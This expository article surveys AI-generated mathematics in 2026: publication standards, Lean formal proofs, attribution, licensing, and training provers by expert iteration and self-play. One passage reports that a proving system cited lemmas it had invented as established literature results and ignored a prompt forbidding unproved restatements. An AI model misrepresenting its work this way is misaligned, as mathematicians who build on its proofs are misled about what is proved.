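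Weinreich, who argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, cites Thurston's view that mathematicians value the practice of mathematics for its own sake. Weinreich argues that a paper certifies that its author has fully understood something, and that writing it builds the understanding needed to take the ideas further. Weinreich therefore considers reading and explaining a machine's proof a poor substitute for writing a paper, and adds that even the explanation may come from AI, as with Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample.

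David Bessis, a mathematician turned writer, worries about formal proofs in particular. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he objects that people can't always read a proof that Lean has verified, so they may lose the insight that a new proof normally brings. François Charton of the startup Axiom replies that software can translate Lean proofs back into sketches and lemmas for people to work with. This may help, but attempts to explain Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis show that a translation can still be far too long to read.

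András Juhász of Oxford gives a different reply in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that a proof is a product, whereas understanding is a capacity that people acquire only through years of training. Others could build on the unit distance proof because trained mathematicians were there to simplify and explain it. Park concludes that each new machine-generated theorem makes such mathematicians more valuable.

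The sum-product disproof partly supports both Weinreich and Park. Bloom and Sawin helped to write the digested unit distance proof shortly before they and their coauthors disproved the sum-product conjecture, so the writing may well have prepared them for it. But the idea they were writing about came from a machine, and without that idea they might not have returned to the problem. The objection is stronger for the many long proofs that nobody is likely to digest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises funding for workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major AI results, but there are far more results than any such program could cover.

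### Two older computer proofs

Mathematicians have had decades to build on some earlier computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of almost 2,000 configurations, and a computer helped show that it could contain none of them. Later proofs used fewer configurations, but mathematicians still have no proof they can check without a computer.

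This didn't stop them from using the theorem. Hadwiger's conjecture was that any network needing k colours can be reduced, by deleting points and links and merging linked points, to k points that are all linked to each other. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved the case k = 6. They showed that a smallest counterexample would become a network without crossings if one point were removed. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for the rest, and a fifth is enough for the removed point, so the network cannot need six. For this argument they only had to know that the four-colour theorem is true. (One of the October results is a counterexample to Hadwiger's full conjecture.)

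Researchers also still use discharging, the counting technique by which Appel and Haken showed that their list of configurations was complete. People had developed it before the computer proof. The computer's case checking gave researchers much less to reuse.

The Robbins conjecture had a more readable proof but fewer consequences. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of AND, OR and NOT. Two of them say that order and grouping don't matter when we combine terms with OR. The third is

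NOT(NOT(x OR y) OR NOT(x OR NOT y)) = x.

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that the Robbins equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, by searching through their consequences. The proof was short enough for people to follow and rewrite, but it consisted of a clever series of substitutions that few other problems needed. Later work stayed mostly in the same small area and included the search for the shortest single rule that defines Boolean algebra.

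## What must be published with a machine proof so that others can use it?

A Lean certificate is enough for a mathematician who only wants to cite a theorem, but using the method elsewhere requires an argument that people can follow, references to the theory behind it, and preferably some record of the model's failed attempts. The developer can supply much of this with little effort, whereas outsiders who have only the finished text must reconstruct it.

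### Two sets of recommendations

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine mathematicians and physicists, including W. T. Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. The group surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before the October release.

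AGMAI first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the group fears a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Private models also make individual proofs harder to use, because a reader can't ask the model that wrote a proof to explain a step or try a variation.

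For results that companies release anyway, the advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician understands it, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody does, the company should search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea, even if the model rediscovered it. The company should also have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, and publish details of how it got the result. It should then help fund efforts to understand the proof, but let existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money.

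The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, is mainly for mathematicians and their organisations. It asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, take full responsibility for correctness, and look for the sources of a machine's ideas, stating in the paper when they can't attribute an idea properly. It also suggests that professional organisations require human descriptions of the central arguments. A paper that nobody understands could hardly meet these standards, whereas AGMAI accepts that such a paper may be published first if the company then helps people understand it.

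### What OpenAI supplied in October

OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the group's requests with the release, using details from OpenAI, Constantin, and Leech and colleagues.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | All results came from a model that OpenAI had not released |
| Citations for the ideas in each proof | References in the papers, and a promise of better citations in future releases |
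| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, with every earlier version kept public and a citation block for each paper |
| Prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Both for ten results |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% of results after four days |
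| The number of failures, and how the company chose the problems | The number of problems attempted |

OpenAI most closely followed the recommendations on revisions and citations, which help readers cite a fixed version of a paper. It did much less to show how the model found its proofs. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, OpenAI supplied a manuscript, a reasoning walkthrough and a Lean certificate for each of its ten results in August. In October it had 372 results but still only ten reasoning summaries. Most of the missing prompts should be easy to publish, since OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

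A published summary may leave out the main idea, as the one for Problem 1196 did, so AGMAI also encourages companies to release the model's first, unedited output.

The number of attempts matters because a list of successes shows little about how reliable a model is. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, while the October figures give about 9%. The two rates may come from very different sets of problems, which is a good reason to publish how the company chose them. A count of failures doesn't show which approaches failed, though. In the unit distance problem, it would have helped to know that larger grids from any fixed number field give only Erdős's old bound, because the natural next step would have been to vary the field's degree.

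Some mathematicians reject the release altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and calls the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". OpenAI had already argued in its release announcement that it needs to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists faster. This may justify the testing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published 362 results without the prompts.

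Smaller projects have disclosed more. In the second round of First Proof, four AI systems each attempted ten unpublished research questions once. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports that the organisers released the human and machine solutions, the costs, the referee reports, the logs and the code that ran three of the systems.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva similarly put the original AI outputs for five of their own results on a website and explained who had proposed each problem and why. The results are in Banach space theory, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex agents produced the proofs, which the authors checked and rewrote but did not formalise.

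One of these problems starts from Elton and Odell's theorem that every infinite-dimensional normed space contains infinitely many vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some ε > 0. Tomasz Kania asked whether this still holds in complex spaces if the distance between two vectors is measured after multiplying one of them by a complex number of absolute value 1 that brings it as close as possible to the other. Mathematicians already knew that these distances could all exceed 1, but without extra assumptions about the space, they couldn't rule out that the excess shrinks to zero. The new proof removes those assumptions, and a reader who knows this can look for the step that makes them unnecessary.

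### Why a correct formal proof can be hard to use

The central idea of a proof may take up one line among thousands in a Lean file, and nothing marks it as more important than the routine algebra around it. Authors finish many steps with tactics, commands that make Lean search for the missing argument. The tactic omega, for example, can prove many inequalities between whole numbers. A reader learns that an inequality is true, but not why the author wanted it. Software can shorten these files, but a shorter file may be just as hard to follow.

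Formal proofs can also be hard to reuse in Lean itself. A lemma stated only for the exact numbers in one proof will rarely help with another, and old code may stop compiling when Mathlib changes. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians at a Harvard meeting in October recommended that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained. They consider formal proof a supplement to existing practice and want journals and repositories to make more room for exposition.

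One attempt at such a collection is lean-pool. It contains 129 projects and about 900,000 lines of code, according to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. The lean-pool maintainers update each project to the latest versions of Lean and Mathlib. They use automatic style checks and language-model assessments instead of Mathlib's demanding human review. This lets the collection grow faster, but gives less assurance that people will find the lemmas useful.

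### Problem 728 in Lean and in prose

Erdős Problem 728 illustrates what a translation into prose has to add. The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5·4·3·2·1. Erdős asked whether a!·b! can divide n!·(a + b − n)! infinitely often when a + b exceeds n by a multiple of log n and neither a nor b is small compared with n.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof that it can, and Nat Sothanaphan then turned it into what Moradifam calls a conventional, human-readable argument. That argument begins with n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, so that a + b exceeds n by k. After cancelling factorials, we only need C(m + k, k) to divide C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r.

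Kummer's theorem turns this into a question about digits. For any prime p, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. Suppose k = 2. For m = 4, we need C(6, 2) = 15 to divide C(8, 4) = 70, but 70 is not a multiple of 3. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and doubling it gives 22 with no carries. For m = 5, we need C(7, 2) = 21 to divide C(10, 5) = 252, and it does. In base 3, the number 5 is written 12, and doubling it produces two carries, so 252 is divisible by 3².

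The proof must show that some m works for every prime at once when k is roughly a constant multiple of log m. Primes above 2k cause no trouble, because any such prime that divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k produces enough carries. For each smaller prime, only a few values of m between M and 2M are bad, meaning that they produce too few carries or that an unusually high power of the prime divides one of the next k numbers. Counting the bad values for all these primes shows that they don't include every m in the range, so at least one m works.

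Lean can check the proof without this outline, but a person needs it to see how the small lemmas fit together. Sothanaphan also connects the argument to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance on the divisors of C(2m, m), where a reader can find related techniques. Lean doesn't check the prose, so a translator can introduce new mistakes, but anyone who doubts a step can check it against the formal proof.

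### Checking the formal statement

To make formal statements easier to check, AGMAI asks companies to supply a challenge file, which contains the statement with its proof left blank. A program called Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. A mathematician still has to compare the challenge file with the original problem, but can do so without reading the proof.

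AGMAI also asks for a formalization.yaml file, which OpenAI had already supplied with its August results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's file lists twelve main results, with the name and location of each Lean theorem and the axioms it uses. An outsider can therefore check twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages. The review status in the file was "agent-reviewed", so peer review had not yet begun.

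Such a check is easiest when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A reader must still know Lean's conventions. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib sets the value there to about −0.98. This does no harm here, but if Mathlib had chosen 0, the statement would have been false at 1 unless its author had excluded that point.

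An outside group has also replicated the formal check of this result. Most of the other results had received less attention. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that some of the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, which shows that comparing the statements with the original problems is necessary.

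### Finding the sources

Missing references are unfair to the people who had the ideas, and they make a proof harder to build on. A reader who can't tell where an idea comes from may not find the stronger theorems, known limits and related applications that others have already worked out.

Wood complained that OpenAI's unit distance paper did not properly credit earlier work on class groups and infinite towers of number fields. That work matters to anyone who wants to change the construction. The sum-product disproof, for instance, needed a family of fields whose elements have only real coordinates, and could use one that Martinet had built by 1978. Someone who knew only the towers in the unit distance paper might have spent weeks constructing such a family.

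In the autumn, a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. But this proof, too, did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

A long bibliography does not solve this problem. The October papers have about 23 references each, by DePue's count, but we can't tell from that number whether they include the sources of the main ideas. Related papers can also repeat the same references. The most cited author, Osamu Fujino, has 120 citations, but they come from only 12 of the 372 groups of results.

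Weinreich expects attribution to get worse as companies use models to paraphrase existing arguments, because the paraphrases may obscure where those arguments came from. The literature could then become "a morass of ideas untethered to fixed texts". The literature search that AGMAI requests would help with ideas that a model can recognise in older papers. It would be less reliable for ideas that those papers word differently, and the group accepts that mathematicians may have to finish the work.

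### Who may train on a published proof?

Published proofs are also useful to AI developers. Alper and colleagues object that developers have trained models on mathematical papers and formal libraries under licences and access arrangements that were not designed with AI in mind. Victor Wang, who helped simplify the unit distance proof, has asked whether authors who posted papers on the preprint server arXiv agreed to this use.

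The Leiden Declaration says that nobody should use material as training data without consent. It also calls for publishing agreements to let mathematicians opt out, which is a different standard. Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use a paper until its author objects, so only the consent rule would protect an author who never reads the agreement.

It may also be unclear whether anyone owns a machine-written proof. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. A proof that a model wrote from a single prompt may therefore have little or no copyright protection in the United States, though a person who substantially rewrites it can have rights in the new text. Even where copyright applies, it covers the wording of a proof and not the theorem or the method.

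A company can also restrict training by contract. In 2025 the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Such terms bind the customer who generated a proof, but they don't automatically bind someone else who finds it in a public repository, where the repository's licence matters more.

The terms for reusing Lean code are clearest when the author has chosen a permissive licence. The maintainers of lean-pool accept only projects under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Both licences let anyone copy and modify the code, including for commercial purposes, as long as copies keep the required notices. Neither mentions AI training, and it is unsettled whether a model trained on the code would have to carry those notices. The copyright headers that AGMAI requests in Lean files would at least show who wrote each file and on what terms others may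 use it.

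## Do later machine proofs build on earlier ones?

An AI system can use a published proof without being trained on it. A user can paste the text into the model's input, the model can find it with a web search, or a Lean file can import the theorem from a library. This in-context reuse doesn't change the model's weights.

Later machine proofs can build on earlier ones within days, since this doesn't require a new model. Models, like people, can cite a theorem from its statement alone, but they need the argument to reuse its method. Sometimes the answer alone helps, since knowing that a conjecture is false avoids wasted effort trying to prove it.

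### Three results about the zeta function

Between August and November 2026, AI systems proved three major theorems about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. None of them seems to use an earlier one as a premise, although they look like steps towards a single goal.

In August Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function that provably have real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. The run launched sub-agents about 60 times. Two of these sub-agents supplied the core ideas, one finding the argument that gives a share of one half and the other the argument that gives two thirds. Another 30 launches were failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind the new result to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

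The October theorem, that no zero has real part above 7/8, neither implies the August theorem nor follows from it. It does not determine how many zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and the August theorem leaves open where the other third are. The Riemann hypothesis implies both theorems.

The October proof used human work. Some of its techniques come from Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University. Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

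Later papers, such as the four in the same release that cite it, mostly need only the theorem. This fits Radziwiłł's statement that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker result.

The 7/8 theorem has less precise consequences than the Riemann hypothesis, however. It limits the error in the usual estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, these errors are 10²¹ and 10¹². There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, so the first bound puts the estimate within about 5% of the true count, and the second within about one part in 18 billion.

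### What the Riemann proof took from October

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses an idea from the October release, but apparently not the 7/8 theorem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI's announcement and ends on 16 November.

Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of certain equations modulo a prime. Suppose we can build a nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes 10 times over (with multiplicity 10) at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most 100 solutions. If it vanished only once at each solution, we could conclude only that there are at most 1,000.

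The release contained an argument about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical points very close to 1 where certain functions related to the zeta function would equal zero. Alpöge says he recognised it at once as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. The argument's conclusion was of little use, because a stronger result in the same release already covered it, but its method turned out to be much more valuable.

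A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. The difficulty was that whole numbers have no obvious derivative. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

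*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* outlines the rest of the argument. The theta lifts help to show that certain sums over primes stay below about x^(1/2) throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x. A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would make these sums swing by about x^β, breaking the bound. This rules out every zero to the right of 1/2, including any beyond 7/8, so the proof doesn't need the October theorem. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

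A mathematician saw the connection between a proof by OpenAI's model and the older method, then worked on it with another company's model. This is reuse by a person with AI assistance, so it is weaker evidence that AI systems build on one another's methods on their own.

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein describes it as a rewrite of the original in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages and the original 340,000. The shorter proof establishes nothing new, but it is a clear case of people and a model reworking the method of an earlier machine proof.

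Others used the theorem even sooner. Robin's inequality says that the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n whenever n is greater than 5,040. Mathematicians already knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and someone had formalised the equivalence in Lean. Volunteers could combine that formalisation with Alpöge's proof without understanding the proof, and Maier reports that they did so within two days and that the result passed a full check by Comparator.

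### A proof that depends on two others

The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends much more directly on other machine results. The original problem was to find an algorithm that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but the same question for solutions in fractions remained open.

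One plan was to find equations that single out the whole numbers among the fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, but no algorithm for whole numbers can exist. Nobody could find such equations, and OpenAI's model settled the question with a 62-page proof that doesn't use them.

The model's proof relies on two other new results in the release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. One is a converse theorem for elliptic curves, which are curves such as y² = x³ − 2. Theorems of this type take a group that gives an upper limit on the number of independent points with fractional coordinates on a curve, and show that those points exist. The other is about modularity at the prime 2, meaning that certain symmetries of algebraic numbers come from highly symmetric functions called modular forms.

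In both cases, the later proof uses the theorem itself, so an error in either paper would leave a gap. But these may not be separate discoveries. The release has almost two papers per problem, so some of its internal citations may connect parts of one long argument.

### What happens if one result is wrong?

The effect of an error depends on what the later proof takes from the earlier one.

| Later result | What it takes from an earlier machine result | If the earlier result were wrong |
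|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite the 7/8 theorem | The theorem | They could usually cite the Riemann hypothesis instead |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | Two theorems | The proof would have a gap |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A method | The proof would stand, because Lean has checked it separately |
| Robin's inequality | The Riemann hypothesis | The proof would fail |

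Suppose a theorem depends on three papers, including the one that proves it, and each has a 90% chance of being correct. If errors in the papers are independent, all three are correct with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. For ten papers, the probability is about 35%. These figures somewhat understate a theorem's reliability, because people can repair many errors. When Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, but according to Quanta Magazine they were all minor and correctable.

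Another risk with unchecked machine proofs is that they may rely on invented or unproved lemmas. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) studied the failures of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs. On several problems, its best attempts relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as established results in the literature. In other attempts, it reduced the problem to one unproved lemma that restated it in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. A later author could easily miss such lemmas in a long prose proof, but in Lean each one either has a proof or contains the command "sorry", which marks a gap.

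Lean removes most of the risk of building on earlier proofs when the whole chain compiles as one project, because a later proof can then use an earlier theorem only in exactly the form that Lean accepted. Readers need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not what the intermediate lemmas mean. A lemma may be weaker than its name suggests, but the final theorem is proved as long as the lemma supports it.

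Readers have more to check when successive proofs are in separate Lean files. The later file may assume the earlier theorem as a hypothesis, and Lean then checks only that the conclusion follows from it. For example, the atlas of the Riemann proof describes a separate check of the final steps that assumes the bound on sums over primes. That assumption is harmless because the complete archive proves the bound, but in general someone has to confirm that the assumption in one file matches the theorem in the other.

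For two Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for one meaning of "density". People then corrected the statements to "lower density" and "upper density", and it solved those versions too. Anyone who had already built on the first proofs might have been relying on a different theorem from the one they had in mind.

### Do systems reuse their own lemmas?

Early tests found little evidence that saving proved lemmas helps a system solve later problems, though in principle it should. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that build libraries for reuse, including LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas, and found that they hardly ever reused what they had stored. Their gains seemed to come from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. A 2025 follow-up by the same researchers found that LEGO-Prover's advantage over simple prompting disappeared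 when both had the same amount of computing.

AlphaProof Nexus also uses earlier work, but mostly its own attempts at the same problem. After an unsuccessful round, an agent adds a note to its Lean file about what it has learned, and the next round starts from that file. In the full version, agents also save their files to a shared database. A cheaper model ranks them, and some of the best go into later agents' prompts.

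Work on Erdős Problem 125 shows how an agent can keep partial results. Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the corresponding set for base 4. The agent had to decide whether the set of sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, has positive lower density. Roughly, this means that for all large N, the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

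In one run, the agent set out to prove that the answer was no and split the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof, an older system that the agent can call as a tool, proved the bounds on the sizes of A and B but not the main lemma. The agent kept the proved lemmas and split the main one into smaller steps, first finding powers of 3 and 4 that are close together and then using them to show that there are large gaps between the sums. AlphaProof proved these steps, which completed the proof.

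The full version solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine to a basic version whose agents worked separately, without a shared database or AlphaProof. It also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. So sharing earlier attempts was not essential for these problems, though it may have saved money. The test may underestimate the basic version, because it leaves out any problems that only the basic version could have solved.

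Agents working on one large proof have more reason to share lemmas. For its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a system called Prove2Me, in which each theorem has a "card" in a shared graph. A card can appear before its theorem has a proof, so agents can work on different parts at the same time. The finished project contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

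It is hard to tell from the finished code how well agents reused one another's work. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* finds that each of the 175,187 files in Alpöge's proof, except the last, is imported by at least one other file. But an import only makes a file's lemmas available and doesn't show that they were used. The compact version has just 794 files. Simpler arguments or denser code may explain some of the reduction, but such a large difference suggests that the original contained a great deal of repetition.

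Systems can also prove conjectures that earlier programs produced or helped produce. Researchers used experiments with AlphaEvolve to formulate two variants of a famous conjecture, which says that a graph is determined by the smaller graphs left after deleting each point in turn. AlphaProof Nexus proved one of the variants. It also proved a 1996 conjecture from Graffiti, a program that proposes conjectures about graphs.

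### Compressing 22 million answers

In March 2026 Terence Tao announced a challenge to turn the results of the Equational Theories Project into a short text that a weaker model can use. The project studied 4,694 algebraic laws about a single operation ∘, such as the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x. For each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, people and automated provers settled whether the first implies the second.

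Even at one bit per answer, the full list would take up about 2.75 megabytes, so a short text has to contain rules that each settle many pairs. For example, suppose x ∘ y always equals x. Then every expression equals its first variable, so a law holds exactly when both sides begin with the same variable. The associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z), holds in this case but the commutative law fails, so the associative law cannot imply the commutative law. The same argument rules out an implication for every other pair in which the first law holds and the second fails.

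Another rule covers laws such as x = y ∘ z, where one side is a single variable that does not appear on the other. The right-hand side stays the same whatever x is, so all elements must be equal, and the law implies every other law. A weaker model can apply both rules by looking at the symbols. The hardest pairs of laws may need their own counterexample, sometimes an infinite one, and a short text has room for only a few counterexamples.

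## How are machine-generated proofs used to train models?

Machine-generated proofs improve a model permanently only if a developer trains it on them, usually in a loop called expert iteration. Most of these proofs solve school and competition problems, because models can produce such proofs by the million.

### Expert iteration

With Lean as the checker, the loop has five steps:

1. Collect formal statements of theorems.
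2. Have the current model write several proofs of each statement.
3. Run the proofs through Lean and keep those that it accepts.
4. Add these proofs to the training data and train the model on them.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, adding more statements if possible.

The statements don't need to come with proofs. This is the method's main attraction, since people have formalised only a small part of the mathematics they have written in prose.

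*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to two earlier papers. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever used a language model called GPT-f to write proofs for a proof-checking program. In 2022 Polu and others first used expert iteration for theorem proving, in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. The "curriculum" is a set of statements of varied difficulty, in which proofs of the easier ones prepare the model for the harder ones.

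Lin and colleagues needed many more formal problems to train on than people had written, so they trained two models to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced 1.64 million statements. An existing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then wrote 16 candidate proofs of each available statement. For each statement, they kept one proof that Lean accepted, chosen at random if there were several. They trained a first version of Goedel-Prover on these proofs, used it to attempt the statements again, and continued for eight rounds. They restarted training from the same base model each round, so only the growing collection of proofs carried over.

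Training took less computation than writing or checking the proofs. Writing proofs for the full set of statements took 6 hours on 64 graphics processors, and checking them took 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors. One pass of training took about 12 hours on four graphics processors.

The final model solved 57.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a test of 244 school and competition problems, within 32 attempts each. The previous best model of this type had solved 50.0%. The number of proofs in the training data grew mainly when Lin and colleagues added new statements:

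| Round | Translated statements | Statements with a proof | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 49.5% |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 50.2% |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 54.1% |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 55.8% |

Two more rounds on the same 882,000 statements added about 17,000 proofs, while the larger set in round 7 added about 444,000.

The wording of a formal statement also affects how often the prover succeeds. One problem says that f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is an even function and asks for a proof that a = 0. When the Lean version stated directly that f(−x) = f(x), the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts. When the Lean version instead defined a property called IsEven and used it to state the problem, all 16 attempts failed. Lin and colleagues got better results by training on statements from both translators than on statements from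 either one alone.

### Why the loop stalls on hard problems

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k score is the average of this chance over its problems. For 16 attempts, as in Goedel-Prover, the formula gives:

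| Chance of success per attempt, p | pass@16 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 693 |

With 1,000 problems of each kind, the model would solve about 560 of the easiest and 16 of the hardest in one round. The new training data therefore comes mostly from problems that the model could already solve fairly often. Once it has solved those, the loop produces very little new data.

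In an extreme case reported in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a model had proved about 11% of the statements in a collection called LeanWorkbook. Of 2.5 million attempted proofs it then generated for the remaining statements, only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. At that average rate, 16 attempts at a statement would produce a correct proof less than 0.1% of the time.

The formula also shows why varied attempts are valuable. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, while a second model solves every problem with probability p = 0.5 on each attempt. Both score 50% at pass@1, but at pass@16 the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.998%. Only the second model can keep finding proofs of new problems for the next round.

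Lin and colleagues saw signs of this loss of variety when they continued training Goedel-Prover with reinforcement learning. Its miniF2F score rose from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. The model also began to overuse "try", a Lean command that runs another tactic and continues even if that tactic fails. Average uses per proof rose from 1.5 to about 5.

### A model that invents its own problems

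One remedy is to create easier problems that lead towards the hard ones. In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), one language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. It invents new statements and tries to prove both these and the unsolved statements in the original collection.

Dong and Ma first train the conjecturer on pairs of theorems from the same library file whose proofs use the same lemma. Given the first theorem and the lemma, the model learns to write the second theorem. During self-play, it receives a theorem it has already proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture. For example, given x² + y² ≥ 2xy and the fact that squares are never negative, it might conjecture that x² + y² + z² ≥ xy + yz + zx, which follows from the same fact but needs three squares instead of one.

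A conjecture enters the conjecturer's training data only if the prover proves it at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the chosen lemma. Dong and Ma then discard the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, because a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. Finally, they weight the remaining conjectures so that, as a set, they resemble the unsolved statements. Without this last step, the conjecturer could converge on one narrow type of reliably difficult problem.

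The prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from than the 131 successes above. After about 241 million proofs and 3.6 million conjectures, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%, but it came from a different model, so the gap isn't due to self-play alone. In a controlled test in Isabelle, another proof language, Dong and Ma switched partly trained versions of STP to ordinary expert iteration, and these improved more slowly than STP did.

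A conjecture can be difficult simply because it is messy. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that, in longer runs, a conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty eventually produced long statements of little use. Over 80% of these statements had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or".

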